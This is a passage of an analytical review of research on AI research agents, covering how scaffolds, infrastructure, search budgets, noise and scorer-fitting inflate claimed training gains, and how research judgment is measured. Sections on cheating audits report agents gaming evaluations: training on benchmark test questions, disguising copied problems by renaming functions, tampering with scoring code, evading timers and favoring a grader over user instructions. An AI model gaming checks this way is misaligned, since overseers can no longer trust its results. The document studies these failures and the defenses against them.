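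Toledo and colleagues split such an agent into parts and changed them one at a time. The search policy picks which earlier script to work on next. The operators are the procedures, mostly prompts, that draft, debug or improve a script. AIDE's greedy policy always works on the best script so far. One alternative, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), sometimes returns to weaker scripts in case they lead to better ones. Each run lasted 24 hours.

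| What changed | What stayed the same | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | o1-preview, AIDE | 35.2% to 45.9% |
| Operators | DeepSeek-R1, greedy search | 39.8% to 45.5% |
| Greedy search to MCTS | DeepSeek-R1, new operators | 45.5% to 47% |
| Greedy search to MCTS or evolutionary search | DeepSeek-R1, AIDE's operators | Little or no change |

The largest gain came from running the same model and scaffold on different infrastructure, which includes the hardware and the software that executes the scripts. Developers who test a trained agent on their own infrastructure but copy the baseline from an earlier paper could therefore see a ten-point gain that has nothing to do with training.

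The new operators prompt the model for simple solutions first and show it only the most relevant earlier attempts. They also prompt it to reason more, and it generates about twice as many tokens as a result. The 5.7-point gain may therefore come partly from better prompts and partly from more reasoning.

Upgrading the model can matter less than changing the scaffold. *MARS* (2026) compared two Gemini models using the AIDE scaffold in the same environment. Gemini 2.5 Pro won medals in 15.6% of runs, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview won them in 17.8%. Other scaffolds on the official leaderboard reached 33.3% and 40.0% with these models, though differences in infrastructure may explain some of the gap.

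### Equal budgets and changing rankings

Even a comparison at equal budgets can mislead if it uses only one budget. Toledo and colleagues' agents performed similarly after ten hours and differed clearly only after 19 hours. In 90-hour runs, greedy search with the new operators peaked at a medal rate of about 53% and then declined, because the agent increasingly chose programs that did well only on the validation data.

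In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found similar reversals in evolutionary search. They tested three strategies on five tasks and varied the number and length of separate runs. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with 40.

The unit used to measure the search budget also matters. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that independent attempts often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens. A complicated search can also lose to a simple one on the same task. In *FML-bench* (2026), which runs six agents on 18 machine learning research tasks with the same infrastructure, a greedy agent nearly matched the best tree search. So a trained agent that beats an elaborate scaffold hasn't necessarily beaten the best untrained alternative.

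### Search with and without weight updates

*Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025) compares search with and without training at equal numbers of sampled programs. The baseline follows FunSearch, an earlier method in which a fixed model reads two previous programs and their scores, then writes new ones. The paper's method, EvoTune, runs the same search but periodically trains the model on the results. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two answers to the same prompt more likely relative to the worse one.

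They tested three small models on three problems, with ten runs for each combination. In the bin-packing problem, the program must place arriving items into as few bins as possible. The table gives the average gap between the optimum and the 50 best programs, so lower is better:

| Model | Search only, 22,400 programs | With training, 16,000 programs | With training, 22,400 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
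| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.35 | 4.11 | 3.73 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 3.60 | 3.40 | 3.12 |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 3.33 | 3.32 | 3.18 |

With training, 16,000 programs gave results at least as good as 22,400 without it. Training therefore saved at least about 6,400 programs, but it reduces total compute only if it uses less than generating and testing those programs would. Surina and colleagues acknowledge the extra compute but leave this trade-off to future work. They also report that nearly every training run raised the average score, while improving the top programs took more careful tuning, so a full account of the compute would include the tuning runs.

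Choosing a better model helped more than training a worse one, since the untrained Granite beat the trained Llama.

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test by giving the untrained model three times as many programs as the trained one on some problems. The system stores up to 10,000 earlier programs. At each step it picks 32 of them and asks the model for 16 revisions of each, or 512 new programs in total. One version updates the weights with GRPO after each step, and the other keeps them fixed.

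In one problem, the program must place 26 circles in a unit square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The results are means for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues built on OpenEvolve, an open-source search system.

| System | Programs | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | None | 0.960 |
| OpenEvolve, no training | 512 | 1.096 |
| OpenEvolve, no training | 307,200 | 2.131 |
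| ThetaEvolve, no training | 102,400 | 2.027 |
| ThetaEvolve, no training | 307,200 | 2.099 |
| ThetaEvolve, with training | 102,400 | 2.350 |

Most of the improvement came from the search budget. Increasing the search from 512 to 307,200 programs raised OpenEvolve's result by 1.04, while training raised ThetaEvolve's by 0.25 over the longer untrained run. Wang and colleagues list 307,200 programs for the trained run in a second table. If that number is right, the trained run still did better than the untrained one at an equal budget. A larger model helped more than training did. An untrained model with 8 billion parameters reached 2.635 after 33,280 programs, and training it improved the result by less than 0.001.

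Wang and colleagues report that training consistently beat search alone, but the small model's mean score on a problem about matrices with large determinants was lower with training (0.481) than without it (0.492). The runs without training used three times as many programs, and the best trained run still beat the best untrained one.

They also ran three controls with the small model. In the first, they froze the weights from step 150 of the best of three training runs on circle packing and ran the search again. The search improved faster than with the original weights and reached a better result. Since the scaffold was the same, this is good evidence that the weights had improved, though choosing the best run favors the trained model. The frozen weights also raised average scores on two other problems, so the model had probably learned more than how to produce one good packing.

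Next, they rewarded the model only for writing its edits in the right format and changing the program. This did no better than leaving the model untrained, so better formatting alone doesn't explain the gain from real scores. Fewer crashes could still explain part of it, because a program that crashed earned the full format reward.

Finally, they trained the model with every attempt starting from the initial program. The results were worse than those of ThetaEvolve without training. As in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' kernel experiment, training was much more useful when the scaffold let the model build on earlier solutions.

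### Memory instead of training

The untrained models in these comparisons could see earlier programs but had no written record of lessons from the search. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) adds such a record. The system keeps the weights fixed and writes down practical lessons and promising strategies for later prompts. This memory did better than training in every setting tested, across two search systems, three models and five mathematical problems. With Qwen3-8B, replacing training in TTT-Discover with this memory reduced computation by about 83% to 85%.

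This result weakens the case for training on a single problem. Some of the earlier gains from weight updates may have come from retaining lessons that a better scaffold could have stored as text. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also finds that adding training to a good search with fixed weights is an unnecessary complication.

*HarnessTTT* (2026) gives some evidence in favor of training. It uses one model to search for solutions and another to rewrite the searcher's scaffold. It compares three uses of the scores: updating the searcher's weights, updating the scaffold writer's weights, or giving the scaffold writer feedback in its prompt. All three start from the same weights and scaffold. Updating the scaffold writer's weights gave the best final result on both tasks tested. This gain belongs to both the weights and the scaffold, because the trained weights produced a better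 scaffold.

### Help from a stronger model

Part of a trained agent's score may also come from another model. In *PACEvolve++* (2026), training updates an advisor that chooses which hypothesis to test, and a stronger model writes the code. This lets training focus on judgment. But if the advisor suggests "use a less greedy search", the stronger model has to work out how, so a good result also depends on the stronger model's knowledge.

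Testing the trained and untrained advisors with the same stronger model would isolate the effect of training. Researchers should also run the stronger model without an advisor, because it might do just as well alone.

A stronger model can also influence the weights through the reward. If it grades the agent's plans or predicts experimental results, training teaches the agent to match the stronger model's judgments. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem because the model that inserted their progress markers was no stronger than the untrained agent.

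Gains can also come from the prompt. For three of ThetaEvolve's five problems, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 for ideas and included those ideas in the prompts. The trained and untrained versions received the same prompts, so comparing them is fair, but the small models didn't reach their scores on these three problems unaided.

One of ThetaEvolve's two headline records depended on the solution its search started from. On a problem about bounding a mathematical constant, where lower is better, its 8-billion-parameter model improved the best known value from 1.503164 to 1.503133. The search began from the record solution found by AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system built on Gemini models. Without that solution, the model reached only 1.5068. Wang and colleagues did no training on this problem, so the record isn't evidence that weight updates help.

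Human knowledge can enter through the scaffold in the same way. *AutoMLGen* (Du, Yan et al., 2025) gave an agent a curated library of suitable models, data-preparation methods and competition tricks. The agent averaged a 36.4% medal rate on MLE-bench in 12 hours, half the usual time, without any weight updates. Anyone who trained an agent inside that scaffold would need to compare it with an untrained agent that had the same library.

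### Checking a claimed gain

- Find the untrained version of the same model in the same scaffold and on the same infrastructure. If there isn't one, the result can't show how much training helped.
- Count all the experiments, including those used for training and tuning, and check whether the untrained model had as many. Add the cost of the weight updates.
- Look at the average score and the share of valid attempts as well as the best score. If only the best score rose, extra attempts may be the reason.
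- Check whether each side chose its final solution by validation score or by test score.
- List everything that other models or people supplied, such as code, rewards, hints and starting solutions, and check that the untrained model had the same help.
- Prefer results at several budgets, with enough repeated runs to show how much luck could matter.

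## Do high scores reflect research insight or fitting to the scorer?

A gain can come entirely from the trained weights and still teach nobody anything about machine learning. An agent can raise its score in four ways:

| How the score rose | Example | Does the gain hold on new data of the same kind? | Does it hold on other problems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finding that holds elsewhere | Residual connections, which let a signal skip layers, helped image classifiers and then most other deep networks | Yes | Yes |
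| Tuning for one dataset | Training a small language model on nothing but function calling | Mostly | Often not |
| Selection of lucky noise | Training one network with 100 random seeds and reporting the best run | No | No |
| Reward hacking | Training on the test questions | No | No |

The function-calling example is from *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), in which coding agents had ten hours on one GPU to train a small model for a single benchmark. An agent using GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, a test of whether a model calls software functions correctly, while Google's own version scores 67%. However, the agent only had to do well on this one test, while Google was building a general-purpose model.

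Some solutions fall between these categories. The program that answered with the first word of every tweet broke no rules, but it learned nothing from the data.

### How luck inflates the best score

Suppose an agent writes 100 solutions, each with a true accuracy of 0.80. The accuracy measured on validation data varies around that value with a standard deviation of 0.01, about what a validation set of 1,600 examples would give. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring solution would therefore score about 0.825 on the validation data but average 0.80 on new data.

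| Equally good solutions | How much better the best one looks than it is |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 |

The real figures are usually somewhat lower, because solutions that make similar predictions on the same validation data share much of their luck.

If the solutions do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard formula for that part:

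$$\text{real share of the lead} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the solutions' true quality and $e$ is the standard deviation of the noise specific to each solution. With $s = 0.005$ and $e = 0.01$, the share is 20%. The highest-scoring of 100 solutions would then score 0.028 above the average one but actually be about 0.006 better. Searching still helps in this case, but the true gain is about a fifth of the measured gain.

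Hu and Tang measured fitting to the scorer in Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored higher on a small set of questions. With 16 questions in that set, the final score on them was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

### Why weight updates can make the error last

If each attempt's luck is independent of the last, an idea that gets lucky in one batch is as likely to be unlucky in the next, and the updates due to noise roughly cancel. When training scores every attempt on the same validation set, the luck is no longer independent, and noise can mislead training.

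Suppose ideas A and B are equally good, but the validation set happens to contain examples that suit A, so A always scores 0.81 and B always scores 0.79. If half of a GRPO group tries each idea, the mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and -1. They would be the same if A had scored 0.95 and B 0.65. The same error recurs in every later group, until the model hardly ever proposes B, even though new data might show that B is just as good.

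Systems with fixed weights can also get stuck on a lucky result. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a "KEEP ratchet", in which a change that succeeded by luck becomes the baseline for all later experiments. Hu and Tang point out that this can block real progress, because if a solution worth 0.80 scored 0.825 by luck, a later solution worth 0.81 will probably score lower and the agent will discard it. Their results are consistent with this, although they didn't isolate it as the cause. A developer can fix such a system by restoring an earlier version of the code. If the error is in the weights, the preference for A carries over to the next project, where nobody may think to check for it.

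Training can reinforce reward hacking in the same way, as it did for the kernel models that learned to evade the timer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research tested what OpenAI's o3 model does when the user's instructions conflict with the grader's preferences. The model favored the grader's preferences, increasingly so as training progressed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents involved in a security incident were mainly trying to learn how an evaluation scored them, but it did not identify what in their training caused this.

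### Gaps between validation and test scores

People also overfit to scores they can see. Chan and colleagues found that some human entries on Kaggle had overfitted to the public leaderboard, so MLE-bench compares agents' scores with the private leaderboard.

Toledo and colleagues' agents chose their final programs by validation score, and their results got worse in very long runs. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, investigated why. They took 10% of the labeled data to guide the search and another 10% to choose the final solution, and hid both sets of labels from the agent. A separate program scored every solution on the same examples. In the comparison runs, agents split the data and calculated their scores themselves. The table gives the average percentage of human competitors that the agent beat on 30 Kaggle competitions:

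| Who calculated the validation score | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| A separate program, with hidden labels | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With the separate scorer, the agents kept improving. Choosing the final solution by its score on the search data worked almost as well as choosing it on unseen data, so the agents had not overfit much to the search data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy, inconsistent scoring caused the earlier decline. That is plausible, but the new protocol also prevents agents from gaming their own scores and from making mistakes in the scoring code. In one case, a bug produced perfect validation scores and ruined the rest of the search. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these problems contributed to the decline.

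Newer agents have smaller gaps between the solution with the best validation score and the one with the best test score. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) ran agents based on GLM 5.2 on MLE-bench. When the agent made separate attempts from scratch, the attempt with the best validation score ranked 6.8 percentile points below the attempt with the best test score. In a single long session the gap was 1.9 points, perhaps because the agent kept using the same validation code.

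These gaps overstate what better selection could recover, because the best test score is partly luck too. If 100 equally good solutions had independent test noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best test score would be about 0.025 above the average, but no selection method would do better on new data, on average, than choosing at random.

### Audits of cheating

Rank and colleagues had a language model check the code from each PostTrainBench run for forbidden training data. It flagged 23 cases across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, eight of them on the programming benchmark HumanEval. Gemini 3.1 Pro had none, and GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive flag. An agent using MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 questions of the science benchmark GPQA and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 sometimes disguised copied problems by renaming their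 functions.

Other cases may have been mistakes. One Opus run used a public dataset that contained problems derived from HumanEval. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent that scored 89% on BFCL, often trained on that benchmark's test questions, which the hosting site labels as training data. Flagged runs receive the untrained model's score, so the 89% run presumably passed inspection, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the inspector can miss violations.

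There is only weak evidence that more capable agents break the rules more. Opus 4.6 had both the best average score and the most flags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best average and no flags. The flag rates also describe older models. *TrainExplorer* (2026) runs newer agents on the same benchmark, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses mainly on o3. The model hacked the reward in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. It did so in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, but the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and the scaffolds differed.

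Telling the model not to cheat made little difference. On a task to speed up a fine-tuning script, o3 planned a hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 70% when told not to reward hack and 95% when told to use only methods the designers intended. With 20 runs per prompt, these differences could be due to chance, but neither instruction came close to eliminating the hacking.

Cheating can also make a capability estimate almost meaningless. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. According to eWeek (2026), the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

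*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) places a shortcut that agents can exploit in the data instead of the scoring code. In one task, the training and public test data contain rows about the same entities, such as customers. An agent can score well on the public test by looking up an entity's earlier values, but this fails on a hidden test set with only new entities. The seven agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Across three such tasks, language-model judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking.

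That figure depends partly on what counts as hacking. In half the runs, the prompt only asked for a high public score, and using a customer's history is sensible if the same customers will return. In the other half, the prompt explicitly warned against leakage and overlapping entities, and the rate was still 54.0%. In most of the runs that both judges classified as hacking, the agent had named the shortcut or questioned its own method, so ignorance isn't the main explanation.

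### Protecting the scorer

Locking the evaluation code is an easy way to prevent some cheating. In *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), agents tried to change this code in half of the episodes, and locking it reduced successful tampering to zero. Locking the code doesn't prevent high scores that come from random noise or data leaks, which need other protections.

Running a solution with five different random seeds and taking the mean cuts the noise from luck in training by more than half. It doesn't reduce the luck in which examples the validation set contains, because every run uses the same examples. Removing that luck requires fresh data. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

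Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE-DS*, combine several protections in an environment for testing agents on tables of data:

1. The evaluator splits the data. The agent gets the training data with labels and the validation data without them, and never sees the test data.
2. The agent explores the data and builds a model in a sandbox that blocks access to files and the internet. Its program must accept raw data and do all the preprocessing itself.
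3. When the agent asks for validation, the evaluator runs the program and returns a single score.
4. At the end, the evaluator runs the chosen program in a fresh process and scores it once on the hidden test data.

Hidden checks also look for errors such as fitting a model on validation data. The agent gets general hints about unresolved problems but doesn't learn what triggers each check. Otherwise it could, for example, pass a check by running the command that counts missing values without doing anything about those values. Before penalties, predictive performance makes up 55% of the reward, the quality of the code and process 30%, and the plan's coverage 15%. Serious violations, such as using the target as an input or tampering with protected data, set the reward for that step to zero.

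Tsymbalov and colleagues tested eight models on ten tasks and found that prompting agents to maximize the reward raised it slightly but lowered quality on a hidden test. The reward rose by 0.003, while hidden-test quality, measured on a scale where 0 is a trivial baseline and 1 is a reference model, fell by 0.050. When the prompt also named the public criteria, the reward rose by 0.014 and quality fell by 0.039.

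The results don't show how well GRACE-DS would work as a training environment, because Tsymbalov and colleagues didn't train any model weights. Almost half of the reward depends on the plan and the code checks, and over thousands of updates a model might learn to score well on them without doing better work. The rules also discourage automated searches over settings, so each agent compares only a few models and has little chance to pick one that scored well by luck. If developers used the hidden test score as a training reward, they would need new tasks to find out what the agent had learned.

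### The case for chasing scores

Much of the real progress in machine learning comes from cumulative tuning. Shallow or moderate ideas produced most of the gains in the nanoGPT speedrun, and the final program is much faster.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give evidence that ordinary optimization against a validation score usually finds solutions that generalize to new data. A Claude Opus agent improved a model using validation scores, and another model compressed the agent's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent then had to reproduce the result using only the prompt and the training data. A prompt that short can contain little information about quirks of the validation set, yet the fresh agents largely matched the original performance on eight datasets.

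But when Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score above all else, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. This gap disappeared when fresh agents worked from the short prompts.

They also tried telling agents only whether each new model beat the best one so far, and these agents did at least as well as those that saw full scores. This is a promising protection for search, but it would remove much of the detail that makes scores useful for training the agent's weights, since slight and large improvements would earn the same reward.

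A reliable score also exposes ideas that sound good but don't work. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the model wrote each new instruction to fix observed failures, but after the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the new instructions improved on the current ones.

A score that averages over cases of unequal importance can favor the worse solution, which *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) calls an inversion. For example, a skin lesion classifier could gain a point of accuracy on harmless moles while missing more melanomas, and an agent that saw only the average would keep the change.

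A score also doesn't show why a solution works. One of Bertran and colleagues' agents built a language model with about 30 non-default choices. Fresh agents could match it from a 16-token prompt but not from an 8-token one, which no longer specified the batch size, the relative width of some layers or a normalization step in the attention mechanism. This narrows down which choices matter, but it doesn't show what they do or whether they would help a larger model.

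Suppose a larger batch size lowers the loss in a 25-minute training run. This may be because the GPUs process more text in that time or because the updates are less noisy. The gain could vanish on different hardware in the first case but should remain in the second. A researcher could find out which explanation is right by training with both batch sizes on the same amount of text. The answer would help choose the batch size for the next project, but the test might not improve the score, and then an agent trained only on its scores would get no reward for running it.

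## How can research judgment be measured apart from execution?

The score for a whole research run mixes judgment with execution. As *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) points out, a run can fail at any of several steps, so the final result doesn't show which of the agent's choices were good.

Suppose a task requires one good idea and one correct implementation, and two agents attempt it:

| Agent | Chooses a good idea | Implements it correctly | Succeeds |
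|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| B | 30% | 80% | 24% |

Agent A has much better judgment and agent B is much better at execution, but an end-to-end benchmark gives them the same score. If training raised A's implementation rate to 80%, its success rate would double without any improvement in judgment.

Researchers have tried to isolate judgment by having a model predict results, pick a research direction, or choose experiments for someone else to implement. Many call this ability "research taste".

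### Choosing experiments for a fixed coder

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) splits the work between two agents. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 GPU and reports the result. The Researcher never sees the code. One monitoring model rejects descriptions that contain code or leave research decisions to the Coder. Another sends back reports in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests what to try next.

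Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published an example task they didn't use. The Researcher has about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must select 500 million to train a small language model. The score is the model's loss on new text, with each language counting equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher has to decide whether that is worthwhile, which pages to filter out and what order to put the rest in.

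Each run allows 40 hours of GPU time. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs per task, and recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task. The experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant literature, then worked with the same Coder and budget. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task is the expert baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

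$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{GPU hours the model needs to reach it}}$$

If the expert reaches a score in 40 hours and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. A model that needs all 40 hours to reach a score the expert had after 10 gets a multiplier of 0.25. (Older models are so far behind the experts that Jaffe and Sherburn compare them with GPT-4 and convert the result.)

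The table also gives the final score after 40 hours, scaled so that a deliberately weak submission scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1:

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Best human attempt | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
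| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only one of these models whose entire interval is above the expert baseline. It refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing everyone on the other seven barely changes its multiplier. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models because it sets their average run against the best human attempt. But the intervals treat the human attempts as fixed, so they don't reflect how much the baseline might change with different experts.

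The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration.

These trends can differ so much because progress within a run usually slows down. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.9 after 15 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.9 after 40 hours has a multiplier of 15/40, or about 0.38. A slightly better model that reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.1 has a multiplier of 40/20, or 2. Its final score is only 22% higher, but its multiplier is more than five times as high. The fast trend therefore does measure compute saved, but it doesn't mean that the quality of the results is doubling.

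Separating the Researcher from the Coder could have disadvantaged models, because the Researcher can't inspect the code when a result looks odd. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when a separate copy was the Coder, so there is no sign that the split does much harm. Opus 4.8 wrote the code in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show how much execution matters.

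Even with the split, a Researcher also needs skills other than judgment, because it has to describe an experiment clearly and know what the Coder can build. The monitor rejected about one in nine of the experiments proposed in the best human runs, and three quarters of its rejections of human proposals were for leaving out necessary details. Rejected proposals used no GPU time, so they probably didn't hurt the experts much.

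### Replication, novelty and hidden scores

In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts behind the strongest human attempts first measured how much a result varied between identical runs. They then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. It also tended to combine several training runs in one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

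Fable still beat the expert baseline on average, probably because the tasks' scoring has little noise, so an agent that trusts a single result is rarely misled. In a field with noisier experiments, the same habit could lead to serious errors.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' chosen submissions by novelty. A "tuned" submission follows an existing recipe, a "composed" one combines published parts, a "modified" one changes the structure of at least one part, and an "invented" one contains a part that doesn't exist in the literature. None of the 540 was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the top tenth of runs.

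The human experts didn't invent anything either. Their submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The result therefore doesn't show a gap between models and people. Known methods may be the best choice when a researcher has only 40 GPU hours. But a high multiplier is not evidence of an ability to invent methods.

The visible validation score also helps. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the validation data and told the Researcher only that a hidden score existed.

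| Researcher | Multiplier with visible score | Multiplier with hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

The multipliers roughly halved, although with four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts had worked with visible scores, so these figures may understate how well the models would compare with people under the same conditions. Both models nearly always built their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Working out how to measure progress is an important part of research judgment, and a benchmark that supplies the score doesn't test it.

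TasteVal also gives the model the problem, so it doesn't test whether the model would choose one worth solving. Its experiments run one at a time on a single GPU and usually take less than ten minutes to score, whereas the largest AI companies run many experiments in parallel at far greater scale.

### Predicting the result

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result can often skip it and spend the time on something less certain. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests this skill on pairs of ideas from conference papers. A language model reads a research goal and descriptions of two methods, with the results removed. It then predicts, without writing or running code, which method did better on more of the benchmarks.

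Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The fine-tuned model was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did about as badly. Part of the gain may come from better consistency, because the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Under that rule, a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%.

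Training the model on its own written reasoning as well as the answers didn't help. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was only 48%, and they suspect the reasoning was unsound to begin with.

The comparison with people used only 45 pairs, all about language models. The system was right on 29, while a majority vote of five experts was right on 22. Picking the best expert on each topic in hindsight would have gotten 27 right. The system also correctly predicted 21 of 33 results for unpublished ideas, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

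Published pairs of ideas may be unusually easy to judge, since papers mostly report new methods that beat old ones. Wen and colleagues found similar accuracy whether or not the newer idea won, so the model wasn't simply picking the newer idea. They also found that the model relied somewhat on surface features. Its average accuracy was 81.3% when a feature such as technical complexity pointed to the right answer and 68.5% when it pointed to the wrong one.

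Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model on results from public leaderboards. It picked the better idea in 77.1% of pairs, against 61.1% for GPT-5. However, even the hardest pairs differed by about one standard deviation of the leaderboard's scores, and a research agent often has to choose between ideas much closer than that.

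Jaffe and Sherburn tested models on a harder version of the task, in which they saw the earlier experiments and scores from a TasteVal run and had to predict the exact score of a later experiment. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.61, on a scale where 1 is the typical change between consecutive experiments in that run. Because of random variation between runs, no model could get below about 0.21. The best models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures, and the error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year. The compute multiplier has risen much faster recently, so better score prediction probably isn't the whole reason models now choose better experiments.

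### Forecasts for an agent's own experiments

A working research agent has to predict the results of experiments that it designed itself. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing, along with their code. Each model proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of copies. For each experiment, the model set a threshold for the result to pass, estimated the probability of passing, and ranked the experiment against the other four. Separate coding agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last.

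Kanke graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). Lower scores are better. A forecast that an experiment has an 80% chance of passing scores 0.04 if it passes and 0.64 if it fails.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Base rate from the other papers | 0.240 |
| The agent that proposed the experiment | 0.192 |
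| Average forecast of six models that read only the paper and the plans | 0.179 |

The agents forecast the results of their experiments better than the base rate did. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the written plans, did about as well. The difference was 0.006 in the agents' favor, with a 95% interval that includes zero, so reading the code and searching the literature had not measurably improved the agents' forecasts. This may be partly because the design required each plan to be detailed enough for another model to implement.

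Comparing Brier scores between models can mislead, because each model chose its own experiments. Only 20% of GPT-6 Astra's experiments passed, so always forecasting 20% would have scored 0.16. Astra did better, scoring 0.12. The smaller GPT-6 Luna scored 0.251, worse than the 0.21 it would have got by always forecasting its own pass rate of 29%.

Pass rates also depend on how strict the thresholds are. Four of the agents' experiments tested the idea that a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size, and the reviewing models read all four results as supporting it. Three passed with a threshold of 5 percentage points, but the fourth failed because its threshold was 8. An agent rewarded for passing could learn to set easy thresholds.

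The agents' rankings were less impressive than their forecasts. In 38% of cases, the agents' top-ranked experiment was the one that the auditing models valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment that the agent wrote down first worked about as well.

Kanke acknowledges that models made all of these quality judgments, and made them after seeing the results. The agents also knew that every experiment would run, so they had little reason to rank carefully. An agent that could run only one experiment might choose more carefully.

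### Choosing a research direction

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) examines an earlier decision, about where a project should go next. Trehan and Chopra built 80 pairs of possible directions for 19 machine learning papers. In each pair, one direction came from the paper's own suggestions for future work and the other from a similar paper.

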